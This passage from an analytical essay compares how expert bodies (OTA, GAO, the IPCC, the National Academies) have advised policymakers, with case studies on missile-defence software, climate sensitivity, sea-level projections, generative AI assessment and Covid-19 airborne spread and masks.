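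OTA then listed five options. Congress could accept the SDI office's phased plan, rush whatever would be ready by the early 1990s, or wait until research had shown that the later phases would work. It could also return to the smaller research programme that existed before SDI, with or without a new emphasis on protecting America's nuclear forces. A member of Congress could therefore oppose the phased plan without opposing all research.

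### The attacks and the delay

The attacks had started over Carter's paper. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, generally praised OTA's independence and quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit SDI. According to the Congressional Research Service, Heritage also accused Carter of disclosing highly sensitive information, and experts from the SDI office and Los Alamos questioned his technical accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper. They commended it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted".

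OTA's method made this kind of attack easier. When a committee of eminent people signs a report, opponents have to explain why all of them are wrong. OTA's experts did not sign its reports, so critics could blame the staff.

Heritage also made a technical argument in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which proposed dividing control of the system among many computers so that programmers could solve smaller problems and one broken link would not disable everything. This would help with some failures, but if every satellite ran the same program, a single mistake could still affect all of them. It also would not make the real attack any easier to rehearse. The *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, a paper on plans for better testing methods, gives OTA some support here because it acknowledges gaps between what the system would need and the technology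 likely to be available.

The Defense Department also held up publication. Congress had ordered the study in December 1985, and OTA delivered the classified version at the end of August 1987. OTA then spent seven months negotiating over what the public could read, and complained in its preface that it had found "the wheels of bureaucracy to turn very slowly". The SDI office itself helped to break the deadlock, but the department still refused to release the last three chapters, on how the Soviet Union might defeat the system. OTA protested that adversaries would learn nothing new from them and that withholding them stifled debate at home. It could print the chapters' main conclusions but not the analysis behind them, so outsiders could not check some of the report's most important claims.

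The software finding reached the newspapers in April 1988, before the official release. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. OTA had said only that the chance of such a failure was "significant", which it explained as large enough to take seriously. That could mean 10% or 60%, so a numerical range would have been harder to misread.

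### How the conclusions look now

The United States never deployed the system, so nobody knows how its software would have performed. The first phase did not appear by 2000. OTA thought ground-based lasers aimed by mirrors in space might be deployable between 2005 and 2015, again on very optimistic assumptions, but they did not appear either. This does not prove that either was infeasible, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, Congress never funded the full programme. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that it had been pretty clear to OTA that the technology would not work as claimed. That overstates OTA's certainty, since its main conclusion in 1988 was that major uncertainties remained.

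OTA's reasoning about testing has held up better than any of its dates. It did not depend much on how good programmers were in 1988. If a system becomes reliable through use but must work the first time it is needed, peacetime tests can give only limited assurance, especially against an enemy who is hiding its countermeasures. But the forecast of a "significant probability" of failure was nearly impossible to refute, because even a war in which the software worked perfectly would have been consistent with it.

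### Was OTA too slow?

Both critics and supporters complained that OTA's reports came too late. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that they often arrived well after Congress had decided. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said that a report could take 18 months or more because the studies were comprehensive and the peer review was rigorous. A substantial Academies study takes about as long.

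OTA produced about 750 documents in a little over two decades, or roughly 34 a year, but the total includes background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. In 2019 dollars, it peaked at about $35 million in 1992.

Defenders replied that Congress did not have to wait for the final report. OTA's staff gave briefings, testified and held informal discussions while a study was under way, whereas an Academies committee is not allowed to share its likely conclusions early. Holt also said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful, but that does not show they arrived in time for the votes they were meant to inform. The critics whom the Congressional Research Service quotes speak from memory and do not count the late reports, so it is hard to say how common the problem was.

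The missile-defence study was only partly late. Congress had the classified version years before the early 1990s, when the SDI office wanted a decision about full-scale development, but it had to vote on SDI's budget every year while it waited for the study. The public waited longest, and the Pentagon caused most of that extra delay, which faster analysis would not have prevented.

### Why Congress closed it

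Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, said it duplicated other agencies, although he admitted it had done "a good job". *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay written when OTA faced closure, notes that critics had raised very similar objections when Congress was first considering the office.

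Saving money cannot fully explain why Congress closed OTA. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service and cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million, but this did not become law. Senators also disputed the claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Daniel Inouye pointed out that GAO, Congress's auditor, employed accountants rather than scientists.

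Another explanation is that Republicans thought OTA was biased. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* called this the most significant reason they opposed reviving the office, but their reasons for closing it may have been different. The missile-defence dispute probably contributed to the suspicion, though it was seven years old when OTA closed, and Packard did not rely on it in his case for closure.

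A third explanation is that OTA had too few supporters in Congress. Critics said it served mainly the members of its own board, and in 1995 the House did not formally appoint anyone to that board. This seems to best explain why Congress closed OTA so easily for such a small saving. The drive to cut the budget put OTA at risk, and most members had little reason to rescue it. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office just by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget included no money for it.

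### Technology assessment at GAO

After 1995 Congress turned to the Academies more often, but only for a while. In 2002 GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, began a technology assessment pilot with a study of biometrics at the border. It set up a dedicated science team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had grown from 49 people to a projected 175 and had published 32 technology assessments since 2019. The team also produces two-page briefings in three months and answers some questions from members within 24 hours. GAO has kept OTA's practice of offering policy options in its assessments, but no bipartisan board of legislators oversees them.

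GAO's study of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was slow. On 22 June 2023, Markey and Peters (2023), two Democratic senators, asked GAO for a "detailed technology assessment" of the harms. Their 13 questions ranged from stolen models to the treatment of data workers, and the last was about risks "up to human extinction". FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment* reported that GAO had agreed by the end of the month. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project record kept by a network of parliamentary technology assessors, shows that work on the part about environmental and human effects began only in November. GAO published that part on 22 April 2025, 17 months after starting it and 22 months after the request. Critics of OTA had complained that its studies took 18 months.

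GAO split the senators' request into a series of reports, which gave them some answers in the meantime. The first, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explained how developers build generative AI systems. GAO published two assessments of the technology in 2024 and reported in July 2025 on how federal agencies were using it. This is a sensible way to handle a broad request about a fast-moving subject, because GAO can answer the easier questions before it finishes the harder ones.

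GAO's April 2025 assessment, *Artificial Intelligence*, was cautious. GAO found that companies generally did not report details of their energy and water use. It identified five risks to people and society, including unsafe systems that could help someone do harm, but wrote that "definitive statements" about them were difficult because the technology was changing quickly and developers kept some key technical information private. It did not mention extinction in its summary.

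GAO's options were also mild. Policymakers could do nothing new, encourage companies to share environmental data, encourage more efficient technology, promote existing guidelines for managing AI risks, or help industry agree on standards. GAO gave drawbacks for each, such as companies' reluctance to release data they consider proprietary. But almost anyone could support most of these options at once, whereas policymakers had to choose between OTA's five options on missile defence.

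Six days after GAO published its report, Markey said that the findings confirmed "what we have known to be true" and urged colleagues to pass his bill on AI's environmental effects (*Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts*, 2025). He had introduced that bill in February 2024, more than a year before the report. He reintroduced it in June 2026 as the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*. The new version would require data centres to report their environmental effects, whereas the original proposed a voluntary system. It cites the Energy Department's figures but not GAO's, and it would order a new study within a year. Senator Markey's office (2026) justified the study by saying that there was "no comprehensive federal study" of the full effects. That is compatible with GAO's call for better data, but there is little sign here that GAO's advice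 changed anyone's plans.

GAO has since tried to speed up by writing shorter assessments. In May 2026 it began one on how attackers and defenders use AI in cybersecurity. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment* lists it as due to finish the same year, so it would take less than half as long as the 17-month study.

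## Two climate estimates: a range agreed in a week in 1979 and an ice-sheet figure left out in 2007

GAO hopes to save time by asking smaller questions. The Academies tried this in July 1979, when nine scientists met for five days to estimate how much warming carbon dioxide would cause. Their answer is still close to the accepted one. In 2007 a far larger group, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), could not agree on how much faster the polar ice sheets might flow into the sea, so it left any such speed-up out of its published sea-level forecast.

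### Five days at Woods Hole

Several studies had concluded that rising carbon dioxide would warm the earth, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted an independent opinion on how far to trust them. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the panel, which met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July. Some members consulted each other over the following weeks.

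*Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) assumed that carbon dioxide would double and estimated how much the earth's surface would warm once the climate had settled into a new balance. Climate scientists call this figure climate sensitivity. A full answer would also have required a forecast of how much fuel people would burn, how many trees they would cut down and how much of the carbon would stay in the air, but the report left most of that aside.

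The panel drew on five results from existing computer models of the atmosphere, supplied by Syukuro Manabe's group at a government laboratory in Princeton and James Hansen's group at NASA. Only one of the five was in print. Another was in a manuscript, a third was in a research proposal, and the panel heard about the other two privately. Manabe's one global result was a warming of about 2 °C, and his two simpler models gave about 3 °C for a single hemisphere. Hansen's two results were 3.5 and 3.9 °C.

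Charney and colleagues worked out which way each group was probably wrong, rather than simply averaging these figures. Hansen's models probably lifted too much moisture high into the atmosphere, where it traps heat, and Manabe's probably lifted too little. Snow and ice also reached too far towards the equator in one of Hansen's models, which would exaggerate the extra warming when melting exposes darker ground. They did not reach far enough in two of Manabe's. The panel therefore took 2 °C from Manabe as a rough lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's models as a rough upper bound.

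The panel then added a margin for error. It allowed only 0.5 °C on the low side because it had looked for a strong cooling effect that the models might have missed and found none. It allowed 1 °C on the high side because the effects of high clouds were so uncertain. This produced the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C. The panel called its bounds "at best informed guesses".

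The members also checked the range with a much simpler calculation:

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

Here ΔT is the warming and ΔQ is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 4 watts per square metre. λ is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree it warms. If nothing but temperature changed, λ would be about 4 and the warming about 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. That halves λ and doubles the warming to 2 °C. Shrinking snow and ice lower λ to about 1.7, which gives 2.4 °C. The panel thought λ could be off by 0.8 in either direction, so the warming could be anywhere from 1.6 °C (4/2.5) to about 4.5 °C (4/0.9). Lowering λ by 0.8 adds about 2 °C to the warming, while raising it by 0.8 subtracts only 0.8 °C, which helps explain why the high end was so hard to rule out.

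The panel published no dissent and expressed its doubt mainly through the range, but a policymaker could not tell how much doubt the range represented. In their summary, the members gave 3 °C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". Strictly, a probable error marks a range with an even chance of containing the true value, which would leave about a one in four chance of more than 4.5 °C. But later in the report they wrote that the warming "will be" within the range.

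### Why it was fast, and how it fared

The question was narrow, there were only nine authors, and other people had already done the modelling. Another scientific body had just reviewed what happens to carbon after it enters the air, so the panel could use that work too. Nobody asked the panel to recommend a policy. People other than the authors still reviewed the report, as the National Research Council certified.

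The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change* calls the 1979 assessment the first comprehensive one of warming from carbon dioxide, but the group finished quickly because it covered only part of the subject. Its members warned that they could not predict how the climate of any particular region would change, which is what a farmer or a water company most needs to know.

The range has held up well. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and put it back to 1.5 °C in 2013. In 2021 it gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, which lies inside Charney's. Charney's range held up partly because it was wide. The central estimate is more impressive, because the panel could easily have been a degree out. The panel may also have been lucky, since its members called clouds one of the weakest parts of the models. Later scientists knew the 1979 estimate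 and may have anchored on it, although by 2021 they had far more evidence from past climates and recent warming.

It is harder to say whether the advice came in time, because no particular decision depended on it. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academies' climate board, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". He reasoned that the oceans might absorb heat for decades and hide the warming until much more was unavoidable. This is an early version of the evidence dilemma. Congress responded in 1980 by asking the Academy for a bigger study, which took until 1983.

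### How the IPCC works

The IPCC, which some people want to copy for AI, is a United Nations body whose members are governments. Scientists in three working groups assess published research on the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. The IPCC does no research of its own. An assessment cycle typically takes five to seven years (Al Khourdajie, 2025, *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*). The sixth ran from 2015 to 2023, and the seventh should end in 2029 or 2030.

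The IPCC works on a much larger scale than Woods Hole did. For the physical-science report of 2007, 600 authors handled 30,000 review comments and condensed the result into a 21-page summary for policymakers, the online magazine Grist reported. The sixth assessment had more than 700 authors and ran to about 8,000 pages. Even so, Al Khourdajie reports that the share of indexed climate-change studies the IPCC cited fell from about 60% in its first assessment to about 15% in its sixth. Some of that drop may be healthy selectiveness, but the authors could also be missing important findings.

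Governments accept the long chapters as a whole but approve the summary line by line, and every sentence needs consensus. Delegates meet with the lead authors, who can refuse wording that the chapters do not support. The meeting usually takes about a week, although the physical-science session of 2021 took two. Approval is only a small part of a cycle. Most of the time goes into planning, choosing authors, and writing and reviewing several drafts, which governments also comment on.

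In return, the summary has an authority that few scientific documents have. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) notes that negotiators in the UN climate talks do not usually question it. A government can hardly dismiss a sentence that its own delegates approved. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) credits the first IPCC report with helping to start the negotiations for the UN climate convention, and the second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol. But the need for approval also gives authors a reason to prefer wording that nobody will dispute.

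### The missing ice

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise global sea level by about 5 metres. In 2001 the IPCC expected it to stay stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could lose ice after that. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating sheet attached to the Antarctic Peninsula, unexpectedly broke up in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. The ice-sheet models could not reproduce the breakup or the speedup.

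*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes at least four options for the 2007 report. The report could have used the faulty models with warnings attached, collected estimates from simpler methods, or presented its figures as a probable lower bound. Instead it added up what could be calculated reasonably well, which was the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and melting on the surface of the ice sheets. It also included a small amount for ice flow, assuming the flow would continue at its recent rate. The total was a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century.

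A note in the table described this as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The IPCC also wrote that it could not exclude higher values, and that there was "no consensus" on how large the missing effect might be. It therefore disclosed the omission, but its upper limit was lower than in 2001, when it had been nearly 90 cm. Grist quoted the caveat, but reported that the IPCC had lowered the limit because it understood some of the uncertainties better, when scientists had become less sure about the ice.

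Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that this was a predictable result of seeking consensus. Policymakers fix on whatever number they see, and the caveats in IPCC summaries are often cryptic or missing. They compared it to earlier research on the ozone layer. Before 1985, scientists' models left out certain chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted, and assessments played down the gap until the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole showed how much those reactions mattered.

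In January 2008, *Science* printed a reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, which accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of "several misleading statements". Richard Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon, who had worked on the 2007 report, later told interviewers that the decision was the best judgement possible at the time. They had a good case, because the simpler methods were new and had not been peer reviewed, and the papers that used them missed the IPCC's deadline. The IPCC also has to show hundreds of reviewers and nearly every government where its numbers came from, whereas Charney's panel could rely on a private communication because it was nine people giving their own opinion.

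That defence explains why the IPCC's 2007 report gave no figure for rapid ice loss, but it does less to justify how the report presented the figures it did give. Without any new science, the report could have described 59 cm as the upper limit of only the part of sea-level rise that could be calculated, and given no upper limit for the total.

### Was the drive for consensus to blame?

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on IPCC documents and interviews with the people involved. It attributes the collapse of the old consensus mainly to new data, but also finds that new writing teams and a new chapter structure had made the uncertainty harder to handle. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to agree. This counts against the simplest version of the 2007 criticism, in which scientists suppressed their differences to reach a consensus.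 The scientists seem to have admitted that they had no consensus, and then had no agreed way to put their disagreement into a table.

Other IPCC authors had found ways to report uncertain estimates. For climate sensitivity, they showed the whole spread of published estimates with their probabilities. The working group on the effects of climate change gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its confidence in it. O'Reilly and colleagues suggested that the sea-level authors could have done something similar, but acknowledged that knowing which approach works better would take more research on how policymakers use assessments.

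Judith Curry, a climate scientist who has often criticised the IPCC for overconfidence, reached much the same view in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She blamed excessive confidence in 2001 and a failure in 2007 to explain what had changed, not misconduct. She too wanted the full range of plausible outcomes, including rough calculations. Her agreement is useful because the other critics overlap, with Michael Oppenheimer having co-written the 2007 article, the 2012 study and the paper by Brysse and colleagues.

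Brysse and colleagues proposed a more general explanation, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. They also fear raising false alarms. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole formed, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said it would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Hansen, whose model had supplied the top of Charney's range, made a similar complaint about sea level, writing that caution has its merits but that excessive caution about the ice sheets could "lock in future disasters" (Hansen 2007).

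The record gives this idea some support. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. But the IPCC's first report had overestimated the rise in both temperature and sea level, and its statements about hurricanes were, if anything, slightly more forceful than those of a later expert group. Brysse and colleagues admit that they had only a few cases.

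The low sea-level figure can also be explained without assuming that scientists were timid. The panel left out a process it could not model, and that process was much more likely to raise the sea than lower it. Any panel that includes only what it can calculate will produce a low estimate when most of what it leaves out would raise the figure.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the IPCC has since raised its own. Its 2021 report gave a central estimate of 68 cm of sea-level rise for one high-emissions scenario, above the top of the 2007 range. Antarctica lost ice between 2007 and 2017 about as fast as in the IPCC's fastest 2013 projection, according to Yale Climate Connections' *Unknowingly on edge of a climate precipice* (2018). But ten years is a short time for an ice sheet, and some of that loss could be natural variation.

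### Words with numbers attached

One remedy is to give words of doubt fixed meanings. The IPCC has done this since 2001 and revised its rules in 2010. Its authors use two scales. The first expresses probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
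| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The second scale expresses confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. This should help readers tell weak evidence from a split panel, a distinction Academies reports often leave unclear. But "low confidence" can still mean either one unless the authors also print both judgements.

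The IPCC already had a scale of calibrated language by 2007, but it could not have fixed that year's sea-level range because the authors could not agree on a number to apply it to.

"Likely" ranges also leave a lot out. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely rise of 26 to 98 cm by 2100 across its scenarios, according to *Public understanding of climate change-related sea-level rise*. By the IPCC's definition, there could be a one in three chance of falling outside a likely range. If that chance is split evenly, there is a one in six chance of exceeding the top of the range, which is far too high for someone designing a flood barrier. Willy Aspinall, a specialist in expert judgement at the University of Bristol, said that looking only at the likely range "may be misleading" and would lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks.

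In 2021 the IPCC instead gave ranges for the ice processes in which it had medium confidence, such as 55 to 90 cm for the scenario with the 68 cm central estimate. For very high emissions, it also published a projection that included ice processes in which it had low confidence. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports the 83rd percentile of that projection as 1.61 metres. A planner could therefore see both the alarming figure and the IPCC's low confidence in it. This is better than a footnote, though the planner still has to decide how much to spend on a low-confidence risk.

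### Asking the experts separately

The other remedy is structured expert judgement, in which experts give probabilities separately and these are combined by a stated rule. Bamber and Aspinall (2013) used it in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* to estimate the ice-sheet figure that the IPCC had left out in 2007.

Of 26 leading ice-sheet specialists invited to take part in a 2010 survey, 14 answered. Two years later, 13 of them answered the same questions again. For each quantity, such as how fast West Antarctica would be adding to sea level in 2100, each expert gave a middle estimate, with an even chance that the truth was higher or lower. They also gave a low and a high value, meant to have a 90% chance of containing the truth between them.

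The researchers then tested the experts by checking their answers to four of the questions against existing measurements. An expert scored well for accuracy if the true values fell where the expert's stated probabilities implied they should, and for informativeness if the ranges were narrow. Without the second score, experts could do well by giving very wide ranges. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get each expert's weight, and anyone below a set level of accuracy got no weight.

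Finally, they pooled the weighted answers for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, and drew 10,000 random combinations to estimate the total. They allowed for the ice sheets to behave alike or in opposite ways. For example, a warmer ocean might speed up losses in both Greenland and West Antarctica.

The middle estimate was that the ice sheets would raise the sea by 29 cm by 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. When Bamber and Aspinall added seawater expansion and melting glaciers, the total came to between 33 and 132 cm. They added the low values of each part to get the lower limit and the high values to get the upper one, which makes the range too wide unless all the parts turn out low or high together. Even so, their range included a rise of more than a metre, while the IPCC's range six years earlier had stopped at 59 cm.

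The experts also judged whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or natural variation. With equal weights, they put the chance of a trend at about 60% in both surveys. With performance weights, which were based on four questions, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012.

Four questions make a weak test, and Bamber and Aspinall said they would have liked more. With so few, an overconfident expert could easily outscore a well-calibrated one by luck. In a simplified calculation, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has a 66% chance of getting all four right (0.9⁴), while one whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time still has a 24% chance (0.7⁴).

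de Vries and van de Wal, in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (2015), made a different objection. The experts had disagreed strongly, and the pooled result hid it. They proposed a method of combining the answers that would take the level of agreement into account. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the weighting and that their alternative amounted to averaging the experts' figures. They tried it on 33 expert panels, and in 18 of them the results failed a standard test of accuracy. Roger Cooke invented the weighting method, so he was not a neutral judge, but the reply is convincing about how to combine answers. It is less convincing about what to show. Bamber and Aspinall had put each expert's range in a supplement, and a policymaker who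 read only the paper would have missed how far apart they were.

The most basic objection is that nobody has ever watched an ice sheet like West Antarctica's collapse, so good scores on recent measurements may be a poor guide to how well an expert can judge one. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes this point and adds that experts tend to be overconfident. The extremes, which matter most for safety, are the least reliable part of the result. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* found that estimates for Antarctica changed considerably, especially at the extremes, depending on how researchers turned the experts' answers into a full set of probabilities.

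In 2018 researchers repeated the exercise with 22 experts. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reported about a 5% chance, with high emissions, that total sea-level rise would exceed 2 metres by 2100. A rise of that size was more than twice the IPCC's upper figure from 2013, and the researchers recommended that planners consider it. Years of new research had not narrowed the range, although members of the team wrote in Skeptical Science's *Sea level rise could displace millions of people within two generations* that they might have expected it to.

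## Academies advice in days and weeks: Covid-19, climate and AI cyberattacks

In 1979 the Academies produced a lasting estimate of global warming at a five-day meeting. They have since given quick advice in other ways. In spring 2020 a committee answered the White House's questions about Covid-19 by letter, sometimes within days. In 2025 another committee finished a full consensus study on climate change in 41 days. In June 2026 three specialists published a paper on AI and cyberattacks under the Academies' name, which took at least two months. The consensus study kept the most safeguards but took less time than the three-author paper.

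### Eleven letters in four weeks

As Covid-19 spread in the United States, the White House science office and the health department asked the Academies for advice. The Academies appointed a standing committee, a group that stays together to answer questions as they come up. Harvey Fineberg, a physician who ran a research foundation, chaired the 20-member committee. It first met on 11 March 2020. Three days later it sent its first letter, on whether severe illness among younger adults in Italy meant that the pattern of the disease was changing. By 8 April it had sent 11 letters, about three a week. They were the Academies' first rapid expert consultations, and Fineberg introduced them in the National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultations on the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

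Each letter gives its own date but not the date of the request, so the exact turnaround is unclear. Kelvin Droegemeier, the White House science director, called the committee "a standing army of people" he could question at a moment's notice. The Washington Examiner's *White House-backed panel uses AI to distill data needed to battle coronavirus* reported that answers took days or even hours.

The committee could work this fast partly because it already existed, so nobody had to negotiate a contract or find new members for each question. Staff searched the literature, a few experts drafted an answer, and the Academies' review office ran a quicker version of its usual check. The letter on airborne spread came from the staff, Fineberg and two other experts, and two people reviewed and approved it for the Academies. The letter on fabric masks had two authors, two further contributors, four reviewers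 and three arbiters. The letters therefore carried the committee's name even though not all its members had agreed to the text. They included no dissents, so an official could not tell whether the other members would have answered differently.

A letter was faster than a consensus study, and it was easy to update. On 15 March the committee described how long the virus survives on surfaces, and on 27 March it issued an update with new data and more caveats.

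The pace then slowed. The National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* (2022), the committee's annual report, lists only four more letters between April 2020 and the end of January 2021. Fineberg had expected this because he thought the next questions would take weeks or months to answer. The report calls the letters "profoundly useful and impactful", but it names no decision that any of them changed.

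### The letter on airborne spread

Droegemeier asked whether people could spread the virus by talking, as well as by coughing and sneezing. The answer affected which precautions made sense. Large droplets soon fall to the ground, so keeping a distance and cleaning surfaces should stop most of them. Aerosols are much smaller and can float for hours and build up in a closed room, so ventilation and masks matter more.

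The World Health Organization had already declared on 28 March that the virus was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and had called claims to the contrary "misinformation".

Four days later Fineberg told the White House something quite different, writing in the National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on the Possibility of Bioaerosol Spread of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) that the available studies were "consistent with aerosolization of virus from normal breathing". His best evidence came from a Nebraska hospital, where researchers found the virus's genetic material in the air more than six feet from patients and in the hallway outside their rooms. He also cited a study of the earlier SARS virus in Hong Kong, in which infections in an apartment building had followed the likely path of a plume of warm air. The main weakness, which he acknowledged, was that the Nebraska team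 had not managed to show that the virus in its air samples could infect anyone.

The letter has held up well. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, concluded that Covid-19 spreads largely through the air, and traced how slowly the health agencies accepted this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted a statement accepting airborne spread in September 2020, removed it three days later, and properly acknowledged airborne spread on 7 May 2021. The WHO said that aerosols were important on 30 April 2021, but did not plainly use the word "airborne" on its website until that December. The Academies' letter came 13 months before the CDC's May acknowledgement and the WHO's April statement. Several of these researchers had argued for airborne spread since early in the pandemic and had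 reason to judge the agencies harshly, but the dates of the agencies' statements are easy to check.

But Fineberg had claimed only that airborne spread was possible. He did not estimate how much of the disease spread this way, and he pointed out that nobody had fully established this for any respiratory virus. He also did not suggest opening windows or moving gatherings outdoors. An agency could therefore accept the whole letter without changing its advice. According to a report republished by the Pulitzer Center, the CDC and other health agencies were still insisting that larger droplets were the main route. A firmer scientific claim would have been hard to defend on 1 April because the samples contained no live virus. Recommending better ventilation would have been easier to defend, because it is fairly cheap and does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary.

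### The letter on fabric masks

On 3 April the CDC recommended that people wear cloth face coverings in public where the virus was spreading. Five days later Besser and Fischhoff (2020), in *Rapid Expert Consultation on the Effectiveness of Fabric Masks*, answered a White House question about whether homemade masks worn by people without symptoms protect others. They referred to the CDC's recommendation, so they knew the main decision had already been made. The White House may have heard something earlier, since the Washington Examiner listed masks among the subjects the committee had covered about a week before the letter's date.

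Besser and Fischhoff divided the question of a mask's benefit into four parts: which particles the fabric catches, how well the mask fits, how people behave while wearing it, and which sizes of particle carry the disease. They had some laboratory data on the fabric. In one set of tests, four layers of handkerchief cloth stopped only 0.7% of particles 0.3 microns across. Sixteen layers stopped 63%, but were so hard to breathe through that some wearers would have passed out. Other researchers found that a damp cloth mask cut the droplets from speech to background levels. There were no studies of people wearing homemade masks in ordinary life. Besser and Fischhoff concluded that such masks might reduce the spread of larger droplets, but that the "current level of benefit, if any, is not possible to assess".

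Haste weakened the letter's evidence. The authors had received one result by email. The fabric tests came from an unpublished 2012 report whose raw data were unavailable, and its lead author, Sundaresan Jayaraman, was one of the two experts who contributed to the letter. Another study had tested four coughing patients and found that neither cotton nor surgical masks held back the virus. The journal retracted it within months because the amounts of virus it reported were too small for the test to measure reliably. Both the Academies' reviewers and the journal's had missed this problem.

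Besser and Fischhoff's caution about cloth masks looks reasonable in light of a large randomised trial that Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran in Bangladeshi villages and published in *Science* in 2022. In villages where the researchers promoted surgical masks, about 11% fewer people had both symptoms and a positive blood test for infection. The researchers found no clear effect for cloth masks. The trial does not settle Droegemeier's question either, because it could not separate protection of the wearer from protection of others, and fewer than half the people in the villages wore masks even after the promotion.

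The letter was less successful as advice. DELVE, a British group organised by the Royal Society, looked at similar evidence and sounded far more positive. Its *Face masks for the general public* (4 May 2020) said that masks "could offer an important tool" if people wore them widely where they could not keep their distance. Besser and Fischhoff had asked how much benefit anyone had demonstrated, while DELVE had asked whether masks could plausibly help, which is more useful to an official deciding on a measure that is cheap and easy to reverse. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, a philosophical essay on the pandemic, criticises health authorities more broadly for giving too much weight to randomised trials and too little to evidence about how the virus travels.

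Besser and Fischhoff also considered a possible harm of masks, that wearers might feel safe and stop keeping their distance, but found no studies on this. AIHA (2020), an association of workplace-health specialists, reported that some scientists who study respiratory protection opposed cloth masks for the public. The letter said that the evidence was limited but did not mention that experts disagreed about the policy.

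The CDC had already acted, and British officials made little use of the letter. According to the UK government's page for the *Rapid expert consultation on the effectiveness of fabric masks* (2020), the scientists who advised ministers had the letter available for their 4 June 2020 meeting but did not discuss it.

### A full consensus study in 41 days

The 2025 climate review had a firm deadline. In late July the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the official judgement that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. On 7 August the Academies announced that they would review the evidence that had appeared since 2009. They published the review on 17 September, five days before the EPA stopped accepting public comments.

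The study went through the full consensus procedure. Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the committee. It concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and had "stood the test of time", and that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was now "beyond scientific dispute". These conclusions are far stronger than anything in the Covid-19 letters.

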